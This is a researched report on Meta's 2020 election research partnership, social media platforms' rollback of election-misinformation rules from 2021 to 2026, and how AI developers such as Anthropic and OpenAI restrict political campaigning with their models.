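Meta also gave some outsiders far more access than any ad library or API had. For the 2020 US election, it let 17 outside academics design studies of Facebook and Instagram with its own researchers. BuzzFeed News had reported that funders of an earlier partnership, Social Science One, began to withdraw because Facebook had not delivered the data it promised.

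In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Nick Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the academics took no money from Meta and that the company could not suppress their findings. The team registered its plans in advance so that others could check whether it had left out inconvenient results. Users consented before the researchers analyzed their individual data.

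The researchers could run studies that were impossible from outside Meta. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes an experiment with 193,880 consenting users in which the team removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. Another study measured what political news 208 million American adults could have seen, did see and engaged with. In the first experiments, changing people's feeds altered what they saw but had no detectable effect on how polarized they were.

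Michael Wagner, a journalism professor, observed Meta's 2020 US election research project for three years as its independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission." He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid for the study and could refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds. The academics never held raw data on individual users, and Meta would not let them test new designs for its services.

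The academics sometimes didn't know what they could ask for. Meta refused one team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He had a similar doubt about the order of the papers. Meta had recommended starting with the experiments, which its researchers expected to show the smallest effects, but these were also the quickest to analyze.

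The most serious dispute concerned an experiment that ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The researchers compared Facebook's usual algorithm-ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which seemed to suggest that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation.

During the experiment, however, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed to limit false claims about the election. The published paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a different Meta data set to examine the year around the experiment and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Much of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore have come from these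 emergency measures.

The 24% can't simply be subtracted from the 40.9%, because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and covered different periods. False claims may also have surged after the election, in which case the changes had a larger effect than Bagchi and colleagues estimated. Their criticism doesn't invalidate the comparison for those three months, but the changes make it a poor guide to how Facebook's algorithm works at other times. *Science*, which had published the experiment, ran the criticism in 2024 with an editorial on the problem, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

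The finding that people's attitudes barely changed has held up better. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes another experiment from the same election that cut users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and also found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

These experiments tested how Facebook and Instagram affected people, not whether Meta applied its election rules correctly. Checking that would require a record of what Meta changed and when, but Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues could estimate the changes' combined effect only because they had a separate data set of the links people saw on Facebook. When they published their criticism, Facebook had not updated that data set since 2022.

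## Why did the platforms withdraw so many of their rules?

The platforms began withdrawing their election rules within months of the 2020 election, before they cut off most of the researchers studying them. In March 2021, Twitter stopped enforcing its civic integrity policy against false claims about that election, about two months after publishing a detailed strike system for repeat violations. A spokesperson confirmed this to CNN only in January 2022. According to Dale, in *Twitter says it has quit taking action against lies*, The New York Times had reported in June 2021 that Twitter had loosened its enforcement, but not that it had stopped. The written policy still promised to label or remove "unverified information about election rigging" and mentioned no exception for 2020.

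Twitter said it had designed the policy for use during an election, and that President Biden had already been in office for more than a year. YouTube was still enforcing a similar rule, and that same week it removed a campaign ad in which Billy Long, a Missouri congressman running for the Senate, said Democrats had "rigged" the 2020 election.

### The rollbacks from 2022 to 2026

Meta made its main change in the summer of 2022, when it decided to accept political ads claiming that past elections were fraudulent, while still rejecting ads that questioned an upcoming or ongoing one. The company cited an August 2022 blog post as its announcement, but the passage it pointed to mentioned only rejecting ads against "the upcoming election." Readers had to infer that ads about 2020 were now acceptable. Zahn found in *Meta ad policy allowing 2020 election denial followed warning of political backlash*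 (2023) that the change drew little attention until The Wall Street Journal reported it in November 2023. Pitt Cyber dates the policy change to November 2022, a few months later than Zahn's sources do.

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022. *Social media platforms are backsliding, paving the way for chaos in 2024* (2023), a timeline by the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, records what followed. In early November, Twitter laid off about half its employees. On November 19, Musk reinstated Donald Trump's account after polling users, and five days later Twitter began restoring other suspended accounts.

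Twitter eased its ban on political ads in January 2023, starting with US ads about causes such as voter registration. Media Matters cites a Politico report that nobody bought a political ad there in the next two months. On August 29 the company, by then called X, began allowing ads from US candidates and parties. *X will allow political ads from candidates, parties ahead of US election* (Dang, 2023) noted that this could bring in revenue after many advertisers had left. X said in its announcement that it was expanding its safety and elections teams, but according to Pitt Cyber, it cut half of its election integrity team, including the leaders, the following month.

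Other platforms let Trump return. Meta restored his accounts in February 2023, and YouTube did in March. Meta at first kept special penalties in place for him, including suspension for up to two years, but dropped them in July 2024. Axios' *Meta removes Trump account restrictions ahead of 2024 election* (2024) reports that he had never triggered them.

On June 2, 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud occurred in the 2020 or earlier US presidential elections. It had removed tens of thousands of videos for such claims since December 2020, according to YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*.

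Meanwhile, the companies were cutting staff. Meta eliminated about 21,000 jobs in two rounds, in November 2022 and March 2023, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023. According to US Senate committee reports from June 2023, listed by Pitt Cyber, Meta had laid off 80% of its election staff and YouTube had only one global policy lead for misinformation left.

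Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking program on January 7, 2025. It replaced the outside fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and rate. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* explains that a note adds context to a post without limiting who can see it. In September 2025 YouTube said that creators it had banned under its election and COVID-19 rules could return.

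By October 2026, some US lawmakers wanted companies to change direction. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that senior Democrats responsible for intelligence and election oversight wrote to platforms and AI companies. They asked for stronger protection against lies about voting, covert foreign propaganda and misleading AI-generated material.

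### The count of 17 withdrawn policies

The best-known measure of the retreat comes from the media advocacy group Free Press. *Big Tech Backslide* (Free Press, 2023) counted 17 policies against hate and disinformation that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed over about a year. It also counted more than 40,000 layoffs of employees and contractors.

The 17 were probably not all election policies. According to openparliament.ca, which publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, a Free Press witness told a hearing on the day of the report's release that the companies had weakened their rules on political ads and their privacy rules, the latter to give AI tools access to user data. The press release also mentions COVID-19 rules and limits on fact-checkers. Each policy counts once, so a minor provision could count as much as YouTube's rule on the 2020 election.

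The figure of 40,000 covers far more than election staff. Media Matters' timeline lists about 21,000 job cuts at Meta, 12,000 at Alphabet, 3,000 at Twitter and 4,400 among Twitter's contractors, which add up to 40,400. If Free Press used the same layoffs, its total includes people who sold ads or built virtual reality headsets. Free Press wrote that many of the losses were in trust and safety, the teams that write and enforce content rules, but the total can't be used to work out how many.

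A count of removals also leaves out new rules. In the same period, Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic images and audio, and Meta announced a similar requirement. Platforms change their rules often. *All Change, No Fix* (2021), a review by the nonprofit MapLight, found at least 321 policy changes affecting disinformation and democracy at major platforms in 18 months.

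Wenn (2023), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that July, found that YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Meta had left most of their election misinformation policies unchanged since the 2022 midterms but enforced them inconsistently. Her finding is compatible with Free Press's, because the few rules the platforms dropped covered the most widespread false claim in American politics. In a follow-up, Free Press (2024) reported that none of the companies it had contacted by April 2024 would commit to moderating false claims about the 2020 election.

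### Four explanations and the dates

People have attributed the rollbacks to cost-cutting, Twitter's new owner, political and legal pressure, and fading public attention. The first three can be compared with the dates of the main changes.

| Change | Date | Did Musk own Twitter? | Had the mass layoffs begun? | Did Republicans control the House? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter stops acting on claims of 2020 fraud | March 2021 | No | No | No |
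| Meta accepts ads making those claims | Summer 2022 | No | No | No |
| Twitter reinstates Trump | November 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| YouTube stops removing the claims | June 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X accepts US campaign ads | August 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta ends US fact-checking | January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cost explains the platforms' staff cuts better than it explains their withdrawal of rules. The Jakarta Post's *Tech giants roll back misinformation curbs ahead of 2024 polls* (2023) describes layoffs and cost-cutting as part of the background to the rollbacks, but Twitter and Meta made the first two changes before the mass layoffs began. Revenue doesn't explain Meta's decision on ads either. Zahn reports that Meta spent months in 2022 preparing a possible ban on all political ads. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, supported the ban partly because such ads brought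 in a small share of its revenue. X had a clearer financial motive, since it was losing advertisers.

Musk's purchase of Twitter explains much of what changed there after October 2022, including the return of suspended accounts. But the previous managers had stopped enforcing a central election rule 19 months earlier, and the purchase didn't change who ran Meta or Google. Musk may still have made it easier for his competitors to withdraw their own rules. Media Matters notes that right-wing commentators credited him with influencing YouTube's decision, but their opinion is weak evidence of YouTube's reasons.

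The evidence of political pressure is more direct at Meta. Former employees told Zahn that the company's lobbying staff had warned that rejecting ads about the 2020 election could damage its standing with Republican officials. They also warned that Democrats might object, for example if the rule stopped them from saying that gerrymandering had rigged an election. The lobbying staff's job was to raise the political risks of every option, and they did so for the one Meta eventually chose. Their warnings therefore show that Meta considered politics, but not that politics determined its choice. Katie Harbath, who had left Facebook before the decision, said political considerations would "100%" have been part of it.

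Companies can also respond to politicians who don't yet hold power. Meta settled its ad policy a few months before the 2022 midterms, when many Republican candidates were claiming that Trump had won in 2020. It ended US fact-checking two weeks before Trump returned to the White House. In *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, Isaac and Schleifer (2025) saw that decision as a sign of how Meta was repositioning itself for his presidency.

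Legal pressure explains the timing less well. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued federal officials in May 2022, accusing them of pressuring platforms to suppress lawful speech, including posts about COVID-19 and elections. On July 4, 2023, a district judge barred many officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. YouTube had changed its rule a month earlier and Meta had changed its ad policy in the summer of 2022, so the order could not have caused either decision.

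The case became *Murthy v. Missouri*. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that the officials were likely to cause them future harm. The majority noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had begun moderating before many of the officials' contacts with them. The dissenters thought that White House officials had unlawfully pressured Facebook.

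The lawsuit targeted the government and left the companies free to enforce their own rules, so it probably affected their cooperation with officials more than the rules themselves. Meta reported in November 2023 that the federal government had stopped sharing information with it about foreign election interference that July. The companies had less to fear from the courts after the rulings in *Murthy* and, a few days later, *Moody v. NetChoice*. But Meta still ended US fact-checking six months later, which suggests that political power mattered more to it than legal risk.

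The companies gave reasons similar to fading attention. Twitter said the 2020 election was over. YouTube said two years and one election cycle had passed. Clegg said Meta had designed Trump's penalties for "extreme and extraordinary circumstances." Lower attention also made it easier to withdraw rules without a public argument, as Twitter and Meta did for months.

But politicians were still interested in the 2020 election. In 2022, candidates were campaigning on claims of fraud, and Trump was repeating them. If attention to elections alone determined the rules, platforms should also have restored them as the 2024 election approached. Platforms did bring back some temporary measures that year, when Meta again refused new political ads in the final week of the campaign and Google again paused election ads after the polls closed, but they did not restore the rules on claims about 2020.

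No single explanation covers every change. The companies had been enforcing an expensive and contentious rule against claims that one major party increasingly accepted, and they had less to lose each year by dropping it. Musk's purchase of Twitter, the layoffs and Trump's return to power then allowed them to go further.

### What other industries did

Researchers have seen similar behavior in other industries. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a program that US chemical manufacturers set up after the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster turned public opinion against them. Members promised to follow shared codes on safety and pollution, but the program had no outside checks and no penalties for breaking them. The study compared emissions at members' and non-members' plants and found that members were improving more slowly. A company could use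 the program to improve its reputation without following the codes.

In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (2021), Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie compared digital platforms with older industries such as film and video games, and concluded that companies were more likely to regulate themselves when they faced a credible threat of government regulation. It seems to follow that companies will relax their rules when the threat recedes, but that is an inference, and the paper did not test it on election policies.

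Facebook's early behavior fits the theory, since it built its ad disclosure system while Congress was considering the Honest Ads Act. The later dates fit less well. When Twitter stopped enforcing its rule in March 2021, the threat of regulation was, if anything, growing, because Democrats had just taken control of the White House and Congress, and many of them wanted stricter moderation.

King and Lenox's findings may explain this better. Lawmakers and the public could see Twitter's written rule but could not easily check whether the company enforced it. Twitter kept the rule and stopped enforcing it. Jesse Lehrich of Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns for platform reform, told Dale that he had praised Twitter's 2021 rules, unaware that the company stopped enforcing them two months later.

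The theory also assumes that governments push companies in only one direction. From 2022, Republicans threatened to investigate Meta and Google for removing too much content, while Democrats complained that they removed too little. A company under pressure from both sides might drop a rule because the threat from one side has grown, even if the threat from the other has not weakened. Some of the rules that the Honest Ads Act inspired also survived long after the bill stalled, so a voluntary rule can outlast the threat that produced it.

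### The case for withdrawing the rules

Some people thought the platforms were right to withdraw these rules. A rule against false claims about a recent election may help prevent violence while officials are still certifying the result. Two years later the danger may be smaller, but the rule still restricts what citizens and candidates can say about their own government. YouTube made this argument in 2023, saying removals could curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence."

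YouTube had two and a half years of removals with which to test that claim. But when Axios asked how YouTube had reached its conclusion, a spokesperson pointed to the company's statement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). YouTube also kept the rule for elections in Germany and Brazil. The risk of violence may have been greater in Brazil, where rioters had attacked government buildings in January 2023, but that does not explain why YouTube kept the rule for Germany.

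According to Zahn's source, Clegg thought a democratically accountable institution should settle disputes about the 2020 election, and that a private company should step in only where a claim could cause immediate harm. An ad calling the next election rigged might persuade someone not to vote, while an ad about 2020 cannot change the 2020 result. Some Meta employees disagreed because they believed that the claims had already helped cause the attack on the Capitol, and that lies about the last election could weaken trust in the next one. Meta's distinction between past and future elections would be hard to apply to an ad saying "They stole 2020, and nothing has been fixed."

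The argument for dropping Trump's extra penalties is stronger. Under Meta's special rules, a minor violation, such as posting someone's address without permission, could have kept a presidential nominee off its platforms for the last months of the campaign. The general rules still applied to him after the extra penalties were dropped. Clegg said Americans should be able to hear from the nominees "on the same basis," which critics of Facebook's exemptions for politicians had also asked for.

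Platforms also made many mistakes. The audit of Facebook's political ads found that more than half of the undeclared ads Facebook flagged were not political. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), which announced the end of US fact-checking, Meta's Joel Kaplan estimated that 10 to 20% of the posts it was removing may not have broken its rules. Meta was removing millions of posts a day, so that would mean hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily. Harbath similarly warned in Yang and Zahn's *Can social media companies safeguard the 2024 election against misinformation* that blunt enforcement takes down more legitimate speech than many people would want. She told Zahn that she would probably have made the same decision on ads about the 2020 election.

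FIRE, a US free speech group, welcomed much of what Meta announced in 2025 but was unsure the plans would work. It had worried that European rules would become the standard everywhere, so it was also pleased that Mark Zuckerberg intended to resist foreign governments that wanted platforms to remove more speech.

This case justifies some of the rollbacks better than others. A high error rate is a good reason to narrow a rule or stop removing posts automatically, but a poor reason to lay off the people who review appeals and correct mistakes. Kaplan's estimate also covered removals on every subject, while the fact-checking program mostly led to posts being labeled or shown to fewer people. Twitter left its old rule on its website for months after it stopped enforcing it, which arguments about free speech don't justify.

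### The rules that survived

The platforms kept many of their election policies. YouTube still prohibited false information about when, where and how to vote, and false claims that could discourage people from voting. Google's *Elections misinformation policies* also prohibits encouraging people to obstruct voting and falsely claiming that a candidate is legally ineligible. Meta kept its ban on false voting information, and States United reports that politicians are not exempt from it. Meta also kept its identity check, the "Paid for by" line and the Ad Library.

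Some companies were stricter with paid messages than with ordinary posts. In November 2023, ABC Action News' *Meta now allows 2020 election denialism in political ads* reported that YouTube now allowed videos claiming the 2020 election was stolen, but still banned ads with demonstrably false claims that might significantly undermine trust in an election. When X reopened to political ads, it banned false claims meant to undermine public confidence in an election. It had also promised a transparency center where everyone could review those ads, but States United describes a page where people request the information by filling in a form.

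Most of the surviving rules let a company act without deciding who is right in a political argument. A reviewer can look up a polling date, and an ad library can record an ad without anyone judging whether it is true. False voting instructions can also cause supporters of either party to lose their votes, so neither party has much reason to defend them. By contrast, companies enforcing the rules on the 2020 election had to repeatedly contradict one party's leader. Companies also keep ad libraries because European law requires them.

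TikTok's ban on political ads also survived, even though people can disagree about which ads are political. TikTok has no income from those ads to protect, and it doesn't have to justify accepting one campaign's message and rejecting another's. X's loss of transparency was not typical of the industry either. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) found that ten of 13 companies had improved their overall scores, while the scores of X, Apple and the Russian company VK had fallen.

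Platforms have not always enforced the rules they kept on paper. In 2020, Twitter's *Civic integrity policy update* extended its rules to false claims meant to undermine public confidence in an election. X's *Civic Integrity* (2025) no longer includes that provision for ordinary posts, but it still covers false information about how and when to vote. Under this policy, X applies its own label, which sharply limits a post's reach, only to "critical escalations." Sifaoui (2025), in *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*, found that the earlier version had described labels and reduced reach as the usual response.

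X's policy still prohibits posts that give the wrong election date, but X now treats a user's report of such a post as a request for a Community Note. Other users must write the note, and enough people with differing views must rate it helpful before it appears. The note does not remove the post or limit its distribution. On the day before an election, a false date could reach many voters before anyone corrected it.

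## What do AI developers' rules on political use forbid?

Some AI developers were writing rules on political use in 2023, while social media platforms were withdrawing some of theirs. Most developers agree that people shouldn't use a model to deceive voters. They disagree about honest campaigning, which supports a candidate or cause truthfully and without hiding who is behind it. OpenAI forbids much of it. Anthropic banned nearly all of it in 2024 but now allows it.

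### Which developers banned campaigning in 2024

Klyman sorted the restrictions in 30 developers' policies, as of April 18, 2024, into 127 kinds of prohibited use and recorded which kinds each policy explicitly named. Twenty-six policies named misinformation or disinformation, but only nine named political content, such as campaigning or lobbying. Those nine came from Anthropic, Character.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Midjourney, OpenAI, Perplexity, Stability AI and Twelve Labs, all of them startups. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such ban.

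More policies named misinformation than named child sexual abuse material. Klyman thought this might mean some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. But all 30 policies banned illegal content in general, so developers had less need to name child sexual abuse material separately.

The survey's yes-or-no record can't show how much a rule covers. Anthropic's policy that April banned campaigning only in a list of prohibited business uses, but it counts the same as a ban that applies to everyone. Developers could also restrict campaigns without mentioning politics. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did not let customers automatically post its models' output on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. The rule would have prohibited an automated campaign account on almost any social network.

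Two of the nine, Databricks and Stability AI, had released the weights of their main models. Klyman points out that a long list of bans may be less of a burden for such developers, because they often can't enforce the bans against individual users.

### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic keeps its old policies online, so anyone can compare the wording. The table shows how the company has treated honest campaigning and the targeting of individual voters.

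| In force from | Honest campaigning | Targeting individual voters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Banned for businesses | Banned for businesses |
| June 2024 | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone, as part of campaigning |
| September 2025 | Allowed | Banned for everyone |
| November 2026 | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic began preparing for elections in July 2023, according to its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) took effect that September. The policy prohibited businesses from using Claude for "creating targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums," or for political advocacy and lobbying. It prohibited everyone, including individuals, from using Claude for disinformation campaigns or passing off its output as a person's. A volunteer who asked Claude for help with a truthful leaflet was therefore probably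 not breaking any rule.

In the policy that took effect on June 6, 2024, Anthropic began telling all users, including volunteers, not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position." The ban covered lobbying and requests for votes, donations or public support. Anthropic later described its changes that spring as an expansion to address influence campaigns, voter targeting, impersonation and election interference.

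The words "issue or position" made this rule extremely broad. Read literally, it covered a student's persuasive essay for bike lanes and a parents' group's letter asking the city council for a safer crossing. Facebook had faced a similar difficulty with issue ads, but it asked those advertisers for a disclaimer, whereas Anthropic prohibited the activity.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that, from September 15, it would replace the general ban with a ban on uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved voter and campaign targeting. Users had told the company that the general ban was limiting policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic said the ban had been appropriate given the unknown risks of AI-generated content in elections, and that it still took those risks seriously.

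Anthropic's rule on targeting lasted 14 months. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes it as a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" and reports that the policy in force since November 12, 2026, no longer contains it. *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (InternetUA, 2026) explains the change as a way to allow legitimate civic uses, such as translating voter guides. Anthropic announced the new policy on October 8, but the old one still applied during the US midterm elections on November 3.

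The same update added detail to the rules on deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, and it moved the relevant rules from several sections into one that covers both commercial and political deception.

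Anthropic's current policy forbids users from hiding who is paying for a message meant to influence public opinion or officials. They also may not build or sell tools for fake grassroots campaigns, or set up networks of supposedly unrelated websites so that search engines and AI systems will repeat the sites' claims. The platforms' election policies were not written for this last tactic, which a campaign could use to try to change the answers voters get from chatbots without contacting any voters itself.

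A separate section on elections bans impersonating candidates or election offices, using deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting, and sending large numbers of automated messages that hide their artificial origin. It also bans false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies and voting procedures. The policy no longer contains a general ban on lobbying.

Anthropic also relaxed a requirement for publishers. According to Rijo, the previous policy treated automatically generated content for outside readers as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure of AI involvement. The new policy leaves it off the high-risk list. A political party can now openly run a news site written by Claude without a person checking each story, as long as the stories are not misleading.

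### What OpenAI means by political campaigning

OpenAI has kept its general ban on campaigning but explains it narrowly. The ban in its usage policy is broader than the one in its January 2024 announcement, which covered only building applications for campaigning. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) quotes the policy as banning "any use for ... political campaigning" and contrasts this with the company's election statement, which objects only to scaled campaign messaging and accepts other work by campaigns.

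According to OpenAI's help page, its restrictions cover both direct and implied advocacy for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and they apply to everyone, not only official campaigns.

OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT to prepare internal memos, summarize polls, write code, plan events, analyze data, and draft speeches, scripts and talking points for a person to deliver. Campaigns may not use it to create emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts, to personalize ads, or to decide which voter or donor should get which message. They also may not build chatbots that talk to the public. OpenAI prohibits messages written for individuals or audience segments even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

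These lists are much more useful to a campaign worker than the phrase "political campaigning," but they draw some odd boundaries. If volunteers plan to phone 10,000 voters, ChatGPT can apparently write the script, because a person will deliver it, but it can't write the same words as a text message to the same voters. The distinction depends on the human effort needed to deliver the message. The rule may exist because that effort limits how many messages a campaign can send.

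OpenAI also doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled." AI21's limit of 100 readers was crude, but customers could tell whether they had exceeded it. OpenAI's definition mentions only candidates, parties and ballot measures, so it seems to leave out a mass email supporting a higher minimum wage, unless the increase is on a ballot. OpenAI might treat that email as lobbying, which it also bans, but the help page doesn't define lobbying.

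Someone who read only OpenAI's usage policy could reasonably conclude that a campaign may not use ChatGPT at all, while the help page alone would lead them to expect permission for anything resembling its examples, which OpenAI calls non-exhaustive. OpenAI can also change the help page without changing the policy. It dates each revision of its usage policies in a changelog, but the help page shows only how recently it was last updated.

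OpenAI's reason for the ban has changed too. In January 2024, the company wanted to learn how effective its tools were for personalized persuasion, which researchers can measure. OpenAI now says on its help page that the limits give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI." It is hard to tell when they will have adapted, so the new reason makes it less clear when the ban should end.

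### Political ads and election images in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in some of its consumer products in early 2026, so it had to decide whether to accept political ads, as social media platforms had years before. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that it would not accept them "this cycle," and an update on October 20 confirmed that the ban was still in place. The company presented the ban as consistent with its rule against scaled campaign messaging, since it would be odd to sell a campaign ad space in ChatGPT while barring it from using ChatGPT to write the ad.

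The announcement doesn't define a political ad. If OpenAI uses the same definition as for campaign messaging, an oil company could advertise its view of climate policy as long as it named no candidate, party or ballot measure. If OpenAI uses a broader definition, it will have to sort issue ads from ordinary ones, as Twitter did after 2019. The commitment also covers only "this cycle", so it doesn't apply after the 2026 elections.

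When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, OpenAI has it produce a cartoon-like illustration instead of refusing or making a realistic image. A satirist can still make a point about ballot stuffing, but viewers are less likely to mistake the picture for evidence of a crime. The bans on election interference and on discouraging people from voting still apply to cartoons, since a drawing can also give the wrong election date.

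### Google, Meta, Midjourney and xAI

The other large developers have written less about campaigning. Bernard found that Google's election page covers deceptive ads, manipulated media and YouTube's misinformation rules, but doesn't explain how the company prevents people from making deceptive political content with Gemini or its image and video models. Klyman's survey also found no Google ban on political content.

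Meta's license for its Llama models prohibits creating or promoting disinformation, according to Bernard. Klyman found no ban on campaigning in it, so a campaign could use Llama to write honest, targeted messages without breaking the license. Meta's election statement for 2026 covers labels on AI-generated ads and operations against influence campaigns, but not safeguards for its own models. Google and Meta had both written detailed rules for political ads, but neither seems to have written equally detailed rules for its AI models.

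Midjourney, which makes images, was one of the nine developers that banned political content in 2024. Its ban affects fewer activities than a similar ban at OpenAI would, because campaigns can't use an image generator to write memos or budgets.

xAI, the developer of Grok, is the least restrictive of the companies that Bernard discusses. He found no clear election policy and cites a San Francisco Standard report that its chatbot will readily endorse candidates. xAI had released an early model, Grok-1, without any acceptable use policy, as Klyman notes. At the other end, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, still prohibits use for political campaigns.

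### A fundraising text for mothers

The differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a state senate candidate has a list of 40,000 supporters, 9,000 of whom have told the campaign that they are mothers. A staff member asks a model to write these mothers a text message that describes the candidate's child care plan and asks for $20. The claims are true, the message names the campaign, and the staff member will check it before it goes out.

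OpenAI prohibits this because the message advocates for a candidate and is written for one segment of the campaign's supporters, and because campaign texts are among OpenAI's examples of banned uses. The staff member's review doesn't change this. The campaign also couldn't ask ChatGPT to choose which supporters on its list should receive the appeal.

The rules are less clear if the staff member writes the text and asks ChatGPT only to correct the grammar. OpenAI's election statement allows "everyday writing," but the help page tells campaigns not to set up a workflow that "creates or adapts" scaled messages, and correcting a message's grammar arguably adapts it.

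Anthropic's answer has changed with each version of its policy. In 2023 the company banned businesses from running targeted election campaigns, and an organized campaign probably counted as a business. The June 2024 version banned asking anyone for a political donation. From September 2025 the campaign could have asked all of its supporters for money, but choosing the mothers from its records would probably have counted as targeting based on individual data. The campaign could have argued, though, that 9,000 people are a group, not a set of individual profiles.

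Under Anthropic's current policy, the campaign can send the text as long as its claims are accurate and it uses the supporters' information lawfully. The privacy rules could apply if, for example, the campaign had bought private health data to find out who was pregnant. Anthropic prohibits compiling personal profiles for sale or disclosure without people's knowledge, but only in support of a use that the policy already forbids, and the policy no longer forbids honest campaigning.

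It is unclear whether Anthropic requires campaigns to disclose that AI wrote a text message. Anthropic bans automated messages to voters at scale that "conceal their artificial origin." A campaign would break this rule if it falsely claimed that a volunteer typed the message, but it might not if it simply didn't mention how the message was written, because leaving something out isn't always the same as concealing it. If supporters can reply and Claude answers them, the campaign must tell them they are talking to an AI.

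Small changes to the request can change the outcome, as the two companies' rules read in December 2026.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write the text to 9,000 mothers | Prohibited | Allowed if honest |
| Choose which supporters should get it | Prohibited | Allowed, subject to privacy rules |
| Write it in the voice of an invented mother | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Draft a speech on child care for the candidate | Allowed | Allowed if honest |
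| Run a campaign chatbot that answers mothers' questions | Prohibited | Allowed if it discloses that it is an AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic agree about the invented mother and the speech but disagree about the other requests, in which an honest campaign uses a model to reach many people cheaply. OpenAI treats that scale as a risk in itself, while Anthropic now accepts it unless the campaign deceives people or breaks another rule.

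### Rollbacks or better-drawn rules

Anthropic has loosened its rules twice, and OpenAI interprets its ban narrowly. Whether these count as rollbacks depends on what they newly allow, whether the company's reasons justify allowing all of it, and whether the remaining rule is easier to enforce.

Anthropic's 2025 change was mostly an improvement. The 2024 rule prohibited a lot of ordinary political speech, including speech unrelated to elections. To enforce it, Claude would have had to refuse the student with the bike lane essay. The alternative was to keep the rule but apply it only to some people, which is how platforms got into trouble with their rules on false claims. The reason Anthropic gave also matched the change, because the old rule had restricted research, education and political writing.

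The case for the 2026 change is weaker. An election office that translates a voter guide into Vietnamese may well use individual records to decide who gets it, so the ban on personalized targeting could have stopped a harmless and useful project. But Anthropic could have exempted nonpartisan voting information and kept the ban for candidates and parties. Removing the whole rule also allowed campaigns to use personal data to write a different appeal for each voter. The voter guide example doesn't justify that. Other arguments for it are that campaigns commonly tailor their messages and that they can use models from developers that never banned the practice.

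The change may not have made the policy easier to enforce either. The policy now prohibits less, but much of what it still prohibits depends on facts that Anthropic can't observe. A developer can often see targeting in the request itself, as when a campaign uploads a list of voters with their ages, religions and past donations and asks for a message to each one. Deception can be harder to see, because Claude can't tell from a request whether the volunteer named in a text exists, or whether the campaign will reveal who paid for the text. Because the policy bans misleading information about candidates and policies, Anthropic also has to judge the kind of dispute that Google declined to judge in political ads in 2019.

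The wording on enforcement partly reflects this uncertainty. Rijo notes that Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and can now act when it suspects one. The company also added warnings and usage limits to its penalties, and it now states that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. Acting on suspicion will catch more deceptive campaigns but also more innocent users. When the company is wrong, a warning does less damage than a suspension.

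Anthropic announced both changes about a month before each took effect, whereas Twitter had stopped enforcing its rule on the 2020 election without telling the public.

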